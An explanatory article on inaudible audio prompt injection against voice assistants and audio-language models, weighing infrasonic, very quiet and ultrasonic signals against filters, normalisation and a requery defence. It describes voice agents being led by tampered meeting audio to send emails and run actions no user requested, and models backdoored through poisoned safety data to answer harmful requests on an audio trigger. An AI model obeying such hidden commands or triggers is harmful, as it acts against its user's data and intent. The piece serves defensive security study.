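# Inaudible audio prompt injection: subsonic, very quiet and ultrasonic commands, and whether audio preprocessing removes them

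## What does a speech-enabled AI system take in that its user cannot hear?

Inaudible audio prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that accept sound. The attacker places a signal in a recording or plays it near a microphone. People do not hear the signal, or do not notice it, but it changes what the system does. Research began with voice assistants in the 2010s and now also covers audio-language models, which are language models that process sound directly instead of first transcribing it.

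Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting, but someone who handled the file earlier has added a signal instructing the assistant to collect her private information and email it to an outside address. When she plays the recording before uploading it, she hears only a meeting. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used audio altered in this way to get commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft to run searches, download files and send emails that no user had requested. Such audio can also reach an assistant without the user uploading anything, because an assistant that joins an online meeting takes in the sound of every participant, and some agents fetch media from web pages and chat messages on their own.

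### Why sound invites prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model processes, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. It works because a language model receives instructions and material through the same input, and nothing reliably separates the two.

Chen and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and controls the whole input. The usual example is a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model past its safety training. In indirect injection, an outsider can alter only the data, such as the meeting recording. Their definition includes two requirements that make this attacker's job harder. The model must show the chosen behaviour whatever the user asks, since the attacker neither sees nor controls the request. The altered recording must also stay close enough to the original that the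 user, who is present, suspects nothing, whereas a jailbreaker has little reason to care how the audio sounds.

Text applications can put the user's request in one field and the document in another, which helps somewhat. Speech often has no such fields. If someone holds up a phone and asks what the radio announcer is talking about, the microphone picks up the question and the radio together, so the instruction and the data are in the same audio stream.

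### Two designs, and what each leaves to inspect

In a transcription pipeline, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers it. Speakers from OpenAI, in a 2025 talk for AI Engineer, described the conversion to text as an information bottleneck, because the model that does the reasoning receives only the transcript. This bottleneck helps security somewhat, because a hidden signal can affect the text model only through words in the transcript, which a person or a program can read. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends this design for work that involves many approvals, and mentions storing the transcript and running policy checks on it before the text model responds. If the recogniser transcribes a hidden command correctly and the transcript goes unchecked, the text model receives the command as ordinary text and may well obey it.

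An audio-language model has no such intermediate step. Some models convert sound into discrete tokens, which sit in the input beside the tokens for words; others project continuous acoustic features into the numerical space they use for words, and a few do both. Although the model doesn't need a transcript, products often show one, and it can mislead. OpenAI warns developers in its Realtime API reference that a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech, and that they should treat the transcript as a "rough guide" because it may diverge from the model's interpretation. A logged transcript can therefore look harmless even though the model responded to something else in the sound.

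Developers can ask the voice model itself for a transcript, and OpenAI (2025) published a method for this. But this is a second request with different instructions, and the model processes the audio again. The resulting transcript may be better, but it doesn't record how the model interpreted the sound the first time. Both designs also have a timing problem, because voice interactions typically leave the user no visible record before the system acts (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Sirens' Whisper*).

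### From the air to the model

A microphone turns sound, which is a variation in air pressure, into a voltage. An amplifier raises the voltage, an analogue low-pass filter weakens the highest frequencies, and a converter samples the result, measuring it at regular intervals. A converter that takes 48,000 samples a second can represent frequencies up to half that number, 24 kHz. The filter comes before the converter because anything above this limit would otherwise appear in the recording at a false, lower frequency. The microphone and amplifier respond almost linearly to audible sound, so their output has the same frequencies as the input. Strong ultrasound makes them distort, which can create a copy, within the speech band, of a signal that the ultrasound carries.

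A hidden signal does not need to survive all this intact. For very low frequencies, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* that no stage may remove the signal completely, and that what arrives must stay above the combined noise of the surroundings, the electronics and the rounding to digital values. They also note that the 20 Hz limit is a convention about human hearing. Air also carries slower vibrations.

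Software usually resamples the recording next, commonly to 16,000 samples a second, which leaves nothing above 8 kHz. Most of what matters for recognising speech lies below that. Later processing varies between systems, but OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, is a good example because its front end is published.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the input to the speech recognition model Whisper as an 80-channel log-mel spectrogram, computed on 25-millisecond windows with a step of 10 milliseconds. A spectrogram is a grid of time against frequency, where each cell holds the energy in a short stretch of time and a narrow band of frequencies. The software cuts the recording, which has 16,000 samples a second, into overlapping frames of 400 samples and fades each frame in and out at its edges. A Fourier transform then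 gives the power in each frame at every multiple of 40 Hz from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Eighty overlapping triangular filters pool these values into 80 channels. The filters are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because their spacing follows the mel scale, which approximates how people judge pitch. The software then takes the logarithm of each channel's energy. Whisper handles 30 seconds of sound at once, which becomes a grid of 3,000 frames by 80 channels.

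Whisper's front end has no high-pass filter, so infrasound, which is sound below about 20 Hz, gets in, mostly as a rise and fall at the very bottom of this grid. Whisper's filters came from the Python library librosa, whose filter bank starts at 0 Hz unless the programmer sets another limit. With 80 filters up to 8 kHz on librosa's default mel scale, the lowest filter covers roughly 0 to 74 Hz and peaks near 37 Hz. Other versions of the mel scale move its upper edge but not its start. A 10 Hz tone completes only a quarter of a cycle in a 25-millisecond frame, so within one frame it looks like a slow drift. The fading at the edges of the frame spreads some of that drift into the 40 Hz value, which feeds the lowest channel.

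### Decibels and the 80 dB limit

The last step of the front end concerns quiet sounds. Engineers express ratios of level in decibels, calculated as 20 × log10 of an amplitude ratio or 10 × log10 of a power ratio. Levels in a digital recording can be measured against the largest value the format can hold, in units of dBFS. The loudest possible sample is at 0 dBFS, and quieter samples have negative values.

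Take a 16-bit recording, whose samples reach about 32,768, and add a hidden voice whose peaks reach 33. The level of that voice is

20 × log10(33 / 32,768) ≈ −60 dBFS.

This is a thousandth of the full amplitude and a millionth of the full power. The voice still has 33 steps on either side of zero, enough for the file to hold a coarse version of its waveform.

Whisper's front end would not necessarily discard it either. Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR*, write out the rule. With F as the base-10 logarithm of the energy in a cell, and L as the largest such value in the whole recording, the model receives

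(max(F, L − 8) + 4) / 4.

Eight units of this logarithm are a power ratio of 100 million, or 80 dB. The rule therefore raises every cell more than 80 dB below the loudest cell to a common floor, which erases any detail there. Suppose the strongest cells of the hidden voice are 60 dB below the loudest cell of the meeting. They are 20 dB above the floor and survive, while the weaker parts of the voice, such as soft consonants, are lost. Apart from a tiny fixed minimum that prevents the software from taking the logarithm of zero, this rule is the only step that drops a sound for being quiet, and it measures quietness against the recording's own peak, not against what a person can hear.

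The grid then goes to the encoder, a neural network that turns it into a series of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. In Whisper, a decoder generates text from these vectors. In an audio-language model, the language model receives the encoder's output, as projected features or as tokens, alongside the user's text.

### What the ear leaves out

The usual figure for the range of human hearing is 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but these limits are approximate, and the quietest tone a listener can detect depends heavily on its frequency. Standard threshold curves give this level in dB SPL, decibels relative to a sound pressure of 20 micropascals. The threshold is close to 0 dB at 1 kHz, slightly lower between about 3 and 4 kHz, and nearly 80 dB at 20 Hz, so a 20 Hz tone needs several thousand times the sound pressure of a 1 kHz tone to be audible. Below 20 Hz the threshold keeps rising, though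 people can still notice very strong infrasound. At high frequencies, sensitivity drops steeply, and the drop starts at lower frequencies as people age. Most adults hear the band from 17 to 20 kHz poorly or not at all, but a teenager in the same room might hear a signal there clearly.

A sound's level in dBFS describes the audio file, but whether a person hears the sound also depends on playback volume and background noise. If the user's volume setting plays a full-scale sound at 80 dB SPL, a hidden voice at −60 dBFS reaches her at 20 dB SPL, which is below the background noise of most rooms. With good headphones and the volume turned up, she might hear it during a pause in the louder audio.

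Loud sounds also hide quiet ones, an effect called masking. It is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency, but they don't have to occur at the same time. A loud syllable can cover a faint sound that comes just after it, or even just before. MP3 and similar formats rely on masking when they discard detail that listeners would not miss.

Whisper's front end imitates the ear's sense of pitch with the mel scale and its sense of loudness with the logarithm, but it has no equivalent of the hearing threshold and no real equivalent of masking. A loud sound swamps a quiet one in the same cell of the spectrogram but affects the surrounding cells much less. In those cells, the model still receives a usable value for sounds the ear may not notice.

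### Where a signal can hide, and how it arrives

This leaves an attacker four places to put a signal. The last column below assumes a front end like Whisper's.

| Where the signal sits | Why the listener misses it | What it meets on the way to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 20 Hz (infrasound, loosely "subsonic") | The ear responds only to very high levels | No cut-off, but most of the energy lands at the bottom of the 80 channels |
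| In the speech band, at very low level | It lies under the hearing threshold, the noise of the room or a louder sound | The floor 80 dB below the loudest cell |
| Above about 17 kHz | Most adults hear little or nothing there | Resampling to 16 kHz removes it, unless a microphone has already made a copy in the speech band |
| Inside ordinary speech, music or noise (the host recording) | The listener takes the change for part of the recording, or masking covers it | No step that separates it from the wanted sound |

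An attacker can deliver the signal by altering a file or stream, which the system reads without a loudspeaker or microphone in between. This gives the attacker precise control over the waveform, although a platform that compresses or resamples uploads will disturb it. The signal can also travel over the air, from a loudspeaker to the target's microphone. The attacker then needs no access to any file, but has to cope with echoes, distance, background noise and unfamiliar hardware. Ling and colleagues consider two sources for the signal, nearby devices and innocent-looking media that the victim plays.

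How audio reaches the system limits which frequencies can hide a command. Infrasound is easy to write into a file but hard to produce with a small loudspeaker. The first resampling to 16 kHz removes ultrasound from an uploaded file, so an ultrasonic command needs a physical microphone to bring it down into the speech band.

### Steering and disruption

To succeed, an attack signal must change the model's behaviour as well as reach it. It can steer the model into doing what the attacker chose, such as sending the email in the meeting example, or only disrupt it so that it fails at its task. Both are harmful. A fall in accuracy is enough to demonstrate disruption, but to demonstrate steering, an experimenter has to name the behaviour in advance and then show that the signal produces it, preferably under many different user requests.

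Reports of "inaudible attacks" can blur the difference between disrupting a model and giving it a command. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, interference between 5 and 20 Hz cut one model's accuracy at recognising emotions in speech from 75% to 8%. The interference was not designed to produce a particular answer, and the result gives no reason to think that the same method could make the model send an email.

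Refusals are harder to classify, because an attacker may want the assistant to decline every request, and from the outside this looks much like a breakdown. One way to tell the two apart is to test whether the attacker can choose a different output. An attacker who can prepare one signal that produces a refusal and another that produces a false summary or a phishing link is steering the model, whereas signals that all produce muddled responses only disrupt it.

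## Can sound below the range of hearing steer a model, and does a high-pass filter stop it?

The main evidence on infrasound and audio-language models is the August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, whose emotion-recognition result appeared above. Their method, Intermittent Low-Frequency Lockout, adds the same waveform, between 5 and 20 Hz, to the user's speech for every recording and every model. It makes models fail, sometimes almost completely, but no model followed a command in any of the experiments.

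### The Lockout experiment

The waveform switches on and off, stepping between a few very low frequencies while it is on. Zhang and colleagues based both patterns on ordinary speech. They timed the bursts using the typical length of a connected stretch of attention when one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, processes recordings. The order of the frequencies imitates how the balance between high and low sound shifts during speech, moved down into the infrasonic band. The attacker never queries the target model, so the attack is black-box.

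The tests covered six models and four tasks. The models answered multiple-choice questions about speech, sounds and music from the MMAU benchmark, named the emotion in actors' speech from the RAVDESS dataset, transcribed English speech, and translated English speech into Chinese. Each dataset supplied 100 test items, except MMAU, which supplied 300 across its three parts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first two tasks, with white noise of the same overall strength for comparison.

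| Model | MMAU, clean | MMAU, infrasound | MMAU, white noise | Emotion, clean | Emotion, infrasound | Emotion, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 47 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.7 | 59.3 | 57.3 | 29 | 8 | 12 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 71.7 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| StepAudio2 Mini | 70.0 | 56.3 | 60.7 | 75 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-audio-mini | 61.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
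| Gemini-3.5-flash | 73.7 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 40 | 12 | 17 |

The largest drop was 67 points, for StepAudio2 Mini, which was not used to design the waveform. The models lost 11 to 15 points on MMAU. Scores fell most on questions about speech, by an average of 21.5 points, compared with 9.3 for sounds and 8.5 for music.

A loss of 11 to 15 points is more serious than it may seem, because models can answer many MMAU questions without any audio, such as one that asks for the source of a "moo" sound. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the recordings withheld, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7% and Qwen3-Omni scored 56.6%. Qwen3-Omni's 59.3% under infrasound is therefore not far above its score without audio, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples and scoring.

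RAVDESS has eight emotions, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 12.5%. On clean audio, GPT-audio-mini scored below that and MiniCPM-o only slightly above it, so neither score could fall far. With 100 clips, MiniCPM-o's fall from 18% to 10% could be due to chance, but the falls for StepAudio2 Mini and Qwen2.5-Omni are much too large to be explained that way.

Three models ended at exactly 8%, roughly what a model would score if it named the same emotion for every clip. Measurements inside the model are consistent with this. On the emotion task, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.02, but the probability of the answer the model gave fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, so the model was still confident when it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the models chose, so a collapse onto one answer is an inference. Even if that happened, it would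 be disruption rather than steering, and they did not test whether another waveform could produce a different emotion.

It is also unclear how infrasound interferes with speech when the two barely overlap in frequency. Under attack, the models attended less to the audio and their internal representation of it moved away from the clean version, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. One possible explanation is that a front end like Whisper's sets a floor 80 dB below the loudest spectrogram cell. If infrasound makes one cell 35 dB louder than anything in the voice, the floor rises by 35 dB, and only the strongest 45 dB of the speech keeps its detail.

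Audible noise did about as much damage as infrasound. Across the 18 combinations of model and MMAU category, accuracy averaged 1.2 points lower under infrasound than under white noise, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recorded noise from nature, machines and people gave similar results. The design of the waveform seems to matter somewhat, since a steady low tone and a simple sweep did less harm to Qwen3-Omni. The attack differs from audible noise mainly in that people don't notice it.

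The evidence that people don't notice the infrasound comes from a listening test in which 112 student volunteers rated how noticeable the noise was, from 1 (completely imperceptible) to 7. The infrasound was rated 1.33, compared with 1.17 for clean audio and 3.75 for the next quietest attack. The volunteers listened through headphones or ordinary loudspeakers, most of which reproduce very little at 5 to 20 Hz, so the low rating may be due as much to the equipment as to the limits of human hearing. The test is good evidence that a user who plays a tampered file will notice nothing, but weak evidence about whether someone in a room with a real source of infrasound would notice it.

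Such a person could notice it if it were strong enough. Jurado and Marquardt (2026), in *Infrasound sensation is mediated by intracochlear electrical potentials*, point out that below about 12 Hz people perceive the separate cycles of a steady tone. The review *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* gives average thresholds of about 88 dB at 16 Hz, 96 dB at 10 Hz and 124 dB at 2 Hz.

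### Loudspeakers and microphones

Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who plays the waveform while the user speaks, but they simulated this by adding the waveform to the recording digitally, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone. The experiment is closer to a test of a tampered file, and an attack over the air would face further obstacles.

The loudspeaker is the hardest of these. The pressure from a small loudspeaker depends on how strongly it accelerates the air, so halving the frequency requires four times as much movement for the same pressure. By the standard formula for a small source, producing a 10 Hz tone at 60 dB SPL, roughly the level of conversation, one metre away in the open requires pushing about 50 cubic centimetres of air back and forth. A phone's loudspeaker moves far less than one cubic centimetre. A large subwoofer could do it, and a closed room would help by confining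 the pressure.

The measurements that Zhang and colleagues cite as proof of feasibility used specialised equipment. One team built a rotary source and detected its infrasound with instruments 3.8 km away. Another used a rotary subwoofer that covered 0.01 to 20 Hz in an ordinary room. An attacker with such a device would have some margin before people noticed. Four times the sound pressure of conversation is about 72 dB, which is still 24 dB below the average hearing threshold at 10 Hz. However, a loudspeaker driven hard at these frequencies also produces audible overtones and rattles.

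Microphones are less of an obstacle. A small electret microphone, the cheap type found in many headsets, responded from 0.5 to 20 Hz when researchers coupled it closely to a source. Unmodified Samsung phones recorded energy from explosions near 10 and 20 Hz, but much more weakly than a calibrated infrasound microphone and with distorted timing. Many devices also have analogue filters or voice processing that weaken low frequencies before an application receives the recording, so the amount of infrasound that gets through varies by device.

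### Why infrasound does not carry spoken words

Listeners and speech recognisers tell words apart mostly by patterns of energy between a few hundred and a few thousand hertz. The band from 5 to 20 Hz is too narrow to carry those patterns at normal speed. An attacker could slow a spoken command by a factor of 200, which would bring a component at 4,000 Hz down to 20 Hz. But a one-second command would then last more than three minutes, and a speech recogniser would be unlikely to process it as speech.

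Speech has a slow rhythm below the range of hearing, because people produce several syllables a second, but that rhythm is a rise and fall in the loudness of much higher frequencies. If it were played alone as infrasound, it would keep the timing of the syllables but lose everything that distinguishes one from another.

The band can still carry information in another form. Shannon's formula gives the highest rate at which any system could send data through a noisy channel without errors. With a bandwidth *B* and a ratio *S/N* of signal power to noise power, the limit is

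*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S/N*).

A 15 Hz band with an SNR of 30 dB, a power ratio of 1,000, can carry 15 × log₂(1,001), or about 150 bits a second. At eight bits per character, that is nearly 19 characters a second, a little faster than people normally talk, so a short instruction would fit in a few seconds.

But the formula assumes a receiver that knows the code. Ordinary audio-language models learn from recordings paired with words. In those recordings, low rumble comes from wind, traffic or handling the microphone, and is unrelated to what anyone said. Nothing in this training would teach a model to turn a series of slow pressure changes into letters, even if the model picked them up clearly.

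However, an attacker with white-box access can steer a model without words by computing an adversarial perturbation that pushes it towards a chosen output. The attacker could in principle restrict the perturbation to 5–20 Hz, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. On a front end like Whisper's, such a perturbation would mainly affect the lowest of 80 channels, whereas one in the speech band can change all of them. Success therefore seems less likely, but this is an inference from the front end's design, and no experiment has ruled it out.

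### Could a backdoored model respond to infrasound?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model before it is deployed, usually by adding altered examples to its training data. The model then behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. The trigger doesn't need to contain a message, only to be recognisable to the model, because the behaviour is already in the model.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, built such backdoors into three audio-language models. (Several of the researchers later worked on the Lockout study.) They altered 5% of the safety training examples so that the models would answer harmful requests when the audio had a certain property and refuse them otherwise. Unlike the Lockout results, this is steering. A change in speaking speed or emotional tone worked every time on their main test set. Background noise worked in 89% of cases,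 a change of accent in 51%, and a change in volume in only 5%.

They did not try an infrasonic trigger. It would probably behave more like their background noise than their volume change, because it adds a distinct pattern at frequencies where clean speech has almost no energy, but this is a guess about what the models would learn.

The closest demonstration used ultrasound. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to recognise spoken keywords and used a 21 kHz tone as the trigger. In some set-ups, poisoning less than 1% of the training data was enough to make the network report the attackers' chosen word instead of the spoken one 100% of the time. The trigger also worked over the air, played from a laptop or home cinema loudspeakers to an Android phone. However, the attack depended on the recogniser using an unusual rate of 44,100 samples a second. At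 the common rate of 16,000, the tone would have been lost before reaching the network. Infrasound survives resampling to that rate, so a model with an infrasonic backdoor would not need special settings to receive its trigger.

Models can also learn triggers made of sounds in a particular order. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, trained a backdoor to respond to a beep followed by a bark. The complete trigger raised the speech recognition error rate to 82%, but either sound alone, or the two in reverse order, left it below 15%. Their attack could only disrupt the output, not choose it, because they tampered with a general speech model that other developers would adapt to tasks unknown to the attacker. Still, the order effect suggests that a backdoored model could distinguish several infrasonic patterns and perhaps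 respond differently to each, though none of these studies tested that.

Frequency filters protect against a backdoor only if its trigger lies outside the band that the system needs. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), a study of backdoors in Whisper, notes that a low-pass filter makes ultrasonic triggers harmless, and a high-pass filter should do the same for infrasonic ones. Lin and colleagues tried a tool that keeps only the stretches containing speech. It cut the success rate of their noise trigger from 89% to about 1%, but triggers based on speed and emotion still worked 83% and 76% of the time. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) concerns backdoors activated by the speaker, so removing the trigger would mean removing the voice. Deleting parts of the input indiscriminately works even less well. When Yun and colleagues dropped 40% of the audio frames, their siren trigger worked as well as before,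 while errors on clean speech rose from 11% to 83%.

An attacker who can poison the training data therefore has sturdier options than infrasound, although most of them are audible.

### What a high-pass filter removes

A high-pass filter has a cut-off frequency, below which it weakens sound more and more. How quickly it does so depends on its order. The Butterworth filter is a standard design with an even response above the cut-off, and a fourth-order version reduces the level at frequency *f* by

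10 × log₁₀(1 + (*f*c / *f*)⁸) dB,

where *f*c is the cut-off. For 5 Hz and a cut-off at 80 Hz, the ratio is 16, and the reduction comes to 96 dB.

| Frequency | Cut-off at 80 Hz | Cut-off at 40 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz, bottom of the Lockout band | 96 dB | 72 dB |
| 10 Hz | 72 dB | 48 dB |
| 20 Hz, top of the Lockout band | 48 dB | 24 dB |
| 41 Hz, lowest string of a double bass | 23 dB | 3 dB |
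| 85 Hz, fundamental of a deep voice | 2 dB | less than 0.1 dB |

A cut of 96 dB divides the amplitude by about 65,000. The loudest 5 Hz tone that a 16-bit file can hold would come out at half of one step, so it would be effectively removed. A full-scale 20 Hz tone would still come out at −48 dBFS. The filter has little effect on speech. Even the deepest voices lose only about 2 dB at their fundamental frequency, and people understand one another on traditional telephone lines that carry almost nothing below 300 Hz. A system that also answers questions about music or machinery would do better with the lower cut-off, which preserves most of the bass but removes less of the infrasound near 20 Hz.

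The filter weakens a tone, a coded message and a backdoor trigger equally if they have the same frequency, so an adaptive attacker cannot get an infrasonic signal through by changing its pattern. The attacker would have to make the signal much stronger or move it above the cut-off, where the ear is more sensitive. Normalisation cannot replace the filter, because it scales the voice and the infrasound together. Some detectors rely on low-frequency traces of ultrasonic attacks, so a system that uses one should run it before the filter.

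The filter's position also matters because if strong infrasound overloads the microphone's amplifier or the converter, a later filter cannot restore the detail lost from the voice.

### Asking for a second recording

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different defence, Distributional Requery Guard. It measures how a recording's energy is spread across frequencies and compares the result with two reference profiles, one from clean recordings and one from recordings with low-frequency interference. If the interference profile is the closer match, the system asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings, with an instruction to answer only from what is intelligible and consistent between them.

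When trained on a mixed set of examples, the detector had an F1 score of 90% to 99% across the four datasets. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. The score was lowest on the emotion clips, where the detector caught every attack but only 81% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked clips, as seems likely from the figures, the detector raised false alarms on 23% of the clean clips, compared with 69% for a detector trained only on audiobook speech.

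Each false alarm takes up the user's time and can make the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on answers by forcing a second recording on clean inputs. Most scores hardly changed, but Qwen3-Omni's MMAU score fell from 75% to 62%. Attacks are also much rarer in use than in a test. If one recording in 10,000 contained interference and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean recordings, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

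When the second recording was clean, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.5% to 46.1%. The 28.5% matches the six models' average score under attack across MMAU's speech questions and emotion recognition. Without an attack, that average is 53.6%, so the defence recovered about 70% of the loss. It helped less when the second recording still contained the interference, as it would if an attacker kept playing it. For an uploaded file, there may be nobody to ask for a second recording, and a second copy of the file would contain the same signal.

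### Why did filtering do worse in the study?

Zhang and colleagues also tested suppressing low frequencies directly, and it recovered less than their own defence. This is surprising because, by the filter arithmetic, a steep high-pass filter should have returned something close to the clean recording. The score should then have been near 53.6%, above the best-scoring method's 46.1%.

The gap between the two methods is partly due to an uneven comparison. The requery method received a second, clean recording, while the suppression method had to repair the corrupted one. This explains why requerying succeeded, but not why suppression fell short.

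A weak filter could explain this result. The study names the suppression method but gives no cut-off, slope or other detail. A first-order filter with a cut-off at 20 Hz would reduce sound at 5 Hz by only 12 dB and at 20 Hz by 3 dB, leaving much of the interference in place.

The speech may also have been damaged before it reached the filter. To compare attacks fairly, Zhang and colleagues gave every interfering signal a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, a measure of average strength, of 4 over the whole clip, but they did not state the unit. Audio software often represents samples as numbers between −1 and 1, and speech in that format commonly has an RMS of 0.05 to 0.1. If the researchers used this scale, the interference was 32 to 38 dB stronger than the voice and far outside the normal range.

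If the software then clipped the mixture, cutting every value off at −1 or 1, most of the speech would have been lost while the waveform was on. A sine wave with an RMS of 4 is out of range for almost nine-tenths of each cycle, and during that time the file would hold a constant value instead of the voice. Clipping would explain why suppression did poorly and why raising the amplitude above 4 added little further harm. Rescaling the mixture to fit the range would have been much less destructive, because a filter could still have separated the quieter voice from the infrasound.

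However, the listening test counts against severe clipping. The volunteers heard the same mixture as the models and rated its noise almost imperceptible, but clipping on that scale would have badly distorted the speech. Two adversarial signals with the same RMS, nearly all of it at audible frequencies, also received ratings below 4 out of 7 and lowered the models' MMAU scores by only a few points. Neither result fits a signal more than 30 dB stronger than speech.

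Other readings of the number 4 have problems too. If it means four steps in a 16-bit file, the interference was at about −78 dBFS, and white noise that faint could hardly have cut Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion score from 47% to 12%. If it means four times the RMS of the speech, the interference was 12 dB above the voice. That would better explain the damage to the models, but the published formula does not scale the interference to the speech, and audible signals 12 dB above the voice should have received higher ratings.

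A weak filter and earlier damage to the speech are still the most likely explanations, though both are inferences. Neither would be evidence against a steep filter applied to an intact recording. Repeating the test with a specified filter and samples that no earlier step had clipped would settle the question.

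## Can speech too quiet to notice be obeyed, and does volume normalisation prevent it?

A high-pass filter works against infrasound because a voice system doesn't need those frequencies. No frequency filter can separate a quiet spoken command from the user's voice, because the two occupy the same frequencies and differ only in level. Normalisation scales a recording until its peak or average level meets a set value. This removes nothing from the recording and, depending on what else it contains, either leaves a quiet command at the same level or makes it louder.

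### What normalisation does to a quiet command

Normalisation software measures a recording's level and multiplies every sample by a single factor based on it. This leaves the ratios between the voice, the hidden command and the noise unchanged.

Take a command with an average level of −60 dBFS in a 16-bit file that is otherwise digitally silent. Rounding each sample to one of 65,536 values adds a faint noise. The standard formula puts the SNR of a full-scale tone in such a file at

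6.02 × 16 + 1.76 ≈ 98 dB,

so the rounding noise lies near −98 dBFS, about 38 dB below the command. Normalising the file to −20 dBFS multiplies everything by 100. The command rises to −20 dBFS, the noise rises to −58 dBFS, and the gap is still 38 dB, which is ample for intelligible speech. A user who played the original file at an ordinary volume probably heard nothing, yet the model receives a command as loud as normal talk.

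If the command is instead in a meeting recording that already averages −20 dBFS, the multiplier is 1, so the command stays 40 dB below the voices. If the meeting averaged −35 dBFS, the software would raise everything by 15 dB, and the command would stay 25 dB below the voices.

| Where the −60 dBFS command sits | Level after normalising to −20 dBFS | What it competes with |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a silent file | −20 dBFS | Rounding noise, 38 dB weaker |
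| In a pause of a recording that averages −20 dBFS | −60 dBFS | Whatever background noise fills the pause |
| Under speech at −20 dBFS | −60 dBFS | A voice 40 dB stronger, or 10,000 times the power |

Ordinary processing can create a file that seems silent. Some meeting software records each participant on a separate track. If a later step normalises each track separately, it could raise a −60 dBFS whisper by 40 dB on the track of a participant who seemed to say nothing. The same can happen when software cuts a long recording into chunks and normalises each one, because a long enough pause becomes a quiet file of its own.

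### Does the model need the extra volume?

Whisper's front end already partly adjusts for volume. Multiplying the amplitude by 100 multiplies the energy by 10,000, which adds 4 to every base-10 logarithm in the spectrogram. The floor, set 80 dB below the loudest cell, also rises by 4, so the pattern of the speech is unchanged. After the final division by 4, every value is higher by 1, which is a large shift because the values span only 2 units from the floor to the loudest cell. A very quiet recording therefore reaches the encoder with its pattern intact but its values outside the usual range, and normalisation would bring them back into that range.

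Jeffries, King and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Moonshine* that Whisper's accuracy varied with input volume. They compared a small Whisper model with their own recogniser, Moonshine Base, on clean read speech at a range of volumes. Moonshine Base made fewer errors until they turned the speech down by about 40 dB, and Whisper made fewer below that. If the original recordings averaged about −25 dBFS, which is common for speech, the crossover came near −65 dBFS, slightly quieter than the hidden command in the example. Both models are small and only transcribe speech, so the test measured whether they could recognise quiet speech, not whether a model would obey it.

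Other speech models remove the effect of volume altogether. Some versions of Meta's wav2vec 2.0, for instance, subtract the average from each waveform and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical strength:

*x*′ = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation.

Multiplying the recording by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by 100, so *x*′ stays the same. Models that work on logarithms can get the same result by subtracting each frequency channel's average, because changing the volume only adds a constant to the logarithms. Apart from rounding noise, such a model receives the same input whether the command was at −20 or −60 dBFS. Leaving out normalisation to avoid amplifying hidden speech would therefore not help, because the model rescales the audio itself.

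None of this helps an attacker whose command is played under continuous speech. In a separate test, Jeffries and colleagues added the fan noise of a tablet computer, which they had found to give an SNR of 9 to 17 dB in use. A command 40 dB quieter than another voice has an SNR of −40 dB, about 50 dB worse than the noisier end of that range. Its loudest parts might be detectable in the short gaps between the other speaker's syllables, but a recogniser would get fragments at best. An attack at that level would probably need an adversarial perturbation instead of spoken words.

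### Automatic gain control in a pause

Automatic gain control, or AGC, keeps adjusting its multiplier as the sound changes. Phones, browsers and meeting software use it to even out voices near to and far from the microphone. It turns loud passages down quickly and turns the volume up after the sound has been quiet for a while, usually to some maximum. It can therefore narrow the gap between a loud voice and a quiet one that come at different times, which ordinary normalisation can't do.

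Suppose the meeting's speakers are at −20 dBFS and an attacker has placed the −60 dBFS command in a pause. An AGC with a maximum boost of 30 dB could raise the command to −30 dBFS, only 10 dB below the speakers. If the AGC raises its gain by 10 dB a second, it needs three seconds of quiet to reach full boost, so the attacker would want a long pause or would repeat the command.

The boost raises the background noise too. If the noise in the pause is at −70 dBFS, the command is 10 dB above it both before and after the boost. AGC therefore can't raise a command above the noise if it started below it. Some designs hold their gain steady unless they detect speech, so that they don't amplify an empty room, but a hidden command is speech and would allow the gain to change again.

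A web application can request microphone audio without AGC from the browser, though the device may still apply its own. An application has to measure how quiet a sound originally was before AGC is applied, because the boosted recording no longer contains that information.

### Quiet for the listener, loud for the microphone

Over the air, an attacker can exploit distance. Sound from a small source in the open loses level with distance according to

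20 × log10(*d*₂ / *d*₁) dB.

Sound from a source 5 cm from the microphone is about 30 dB quieter for a listener 1.6 m away, who is 32 times farther from the source. A command that reaches the microphone at 60 dB SPL, the level of conversation, would reach the listener at about 30 dB SPL, which the background noise of many rooms would cover. A hacked earbud or second phone next to the target could be such a source.

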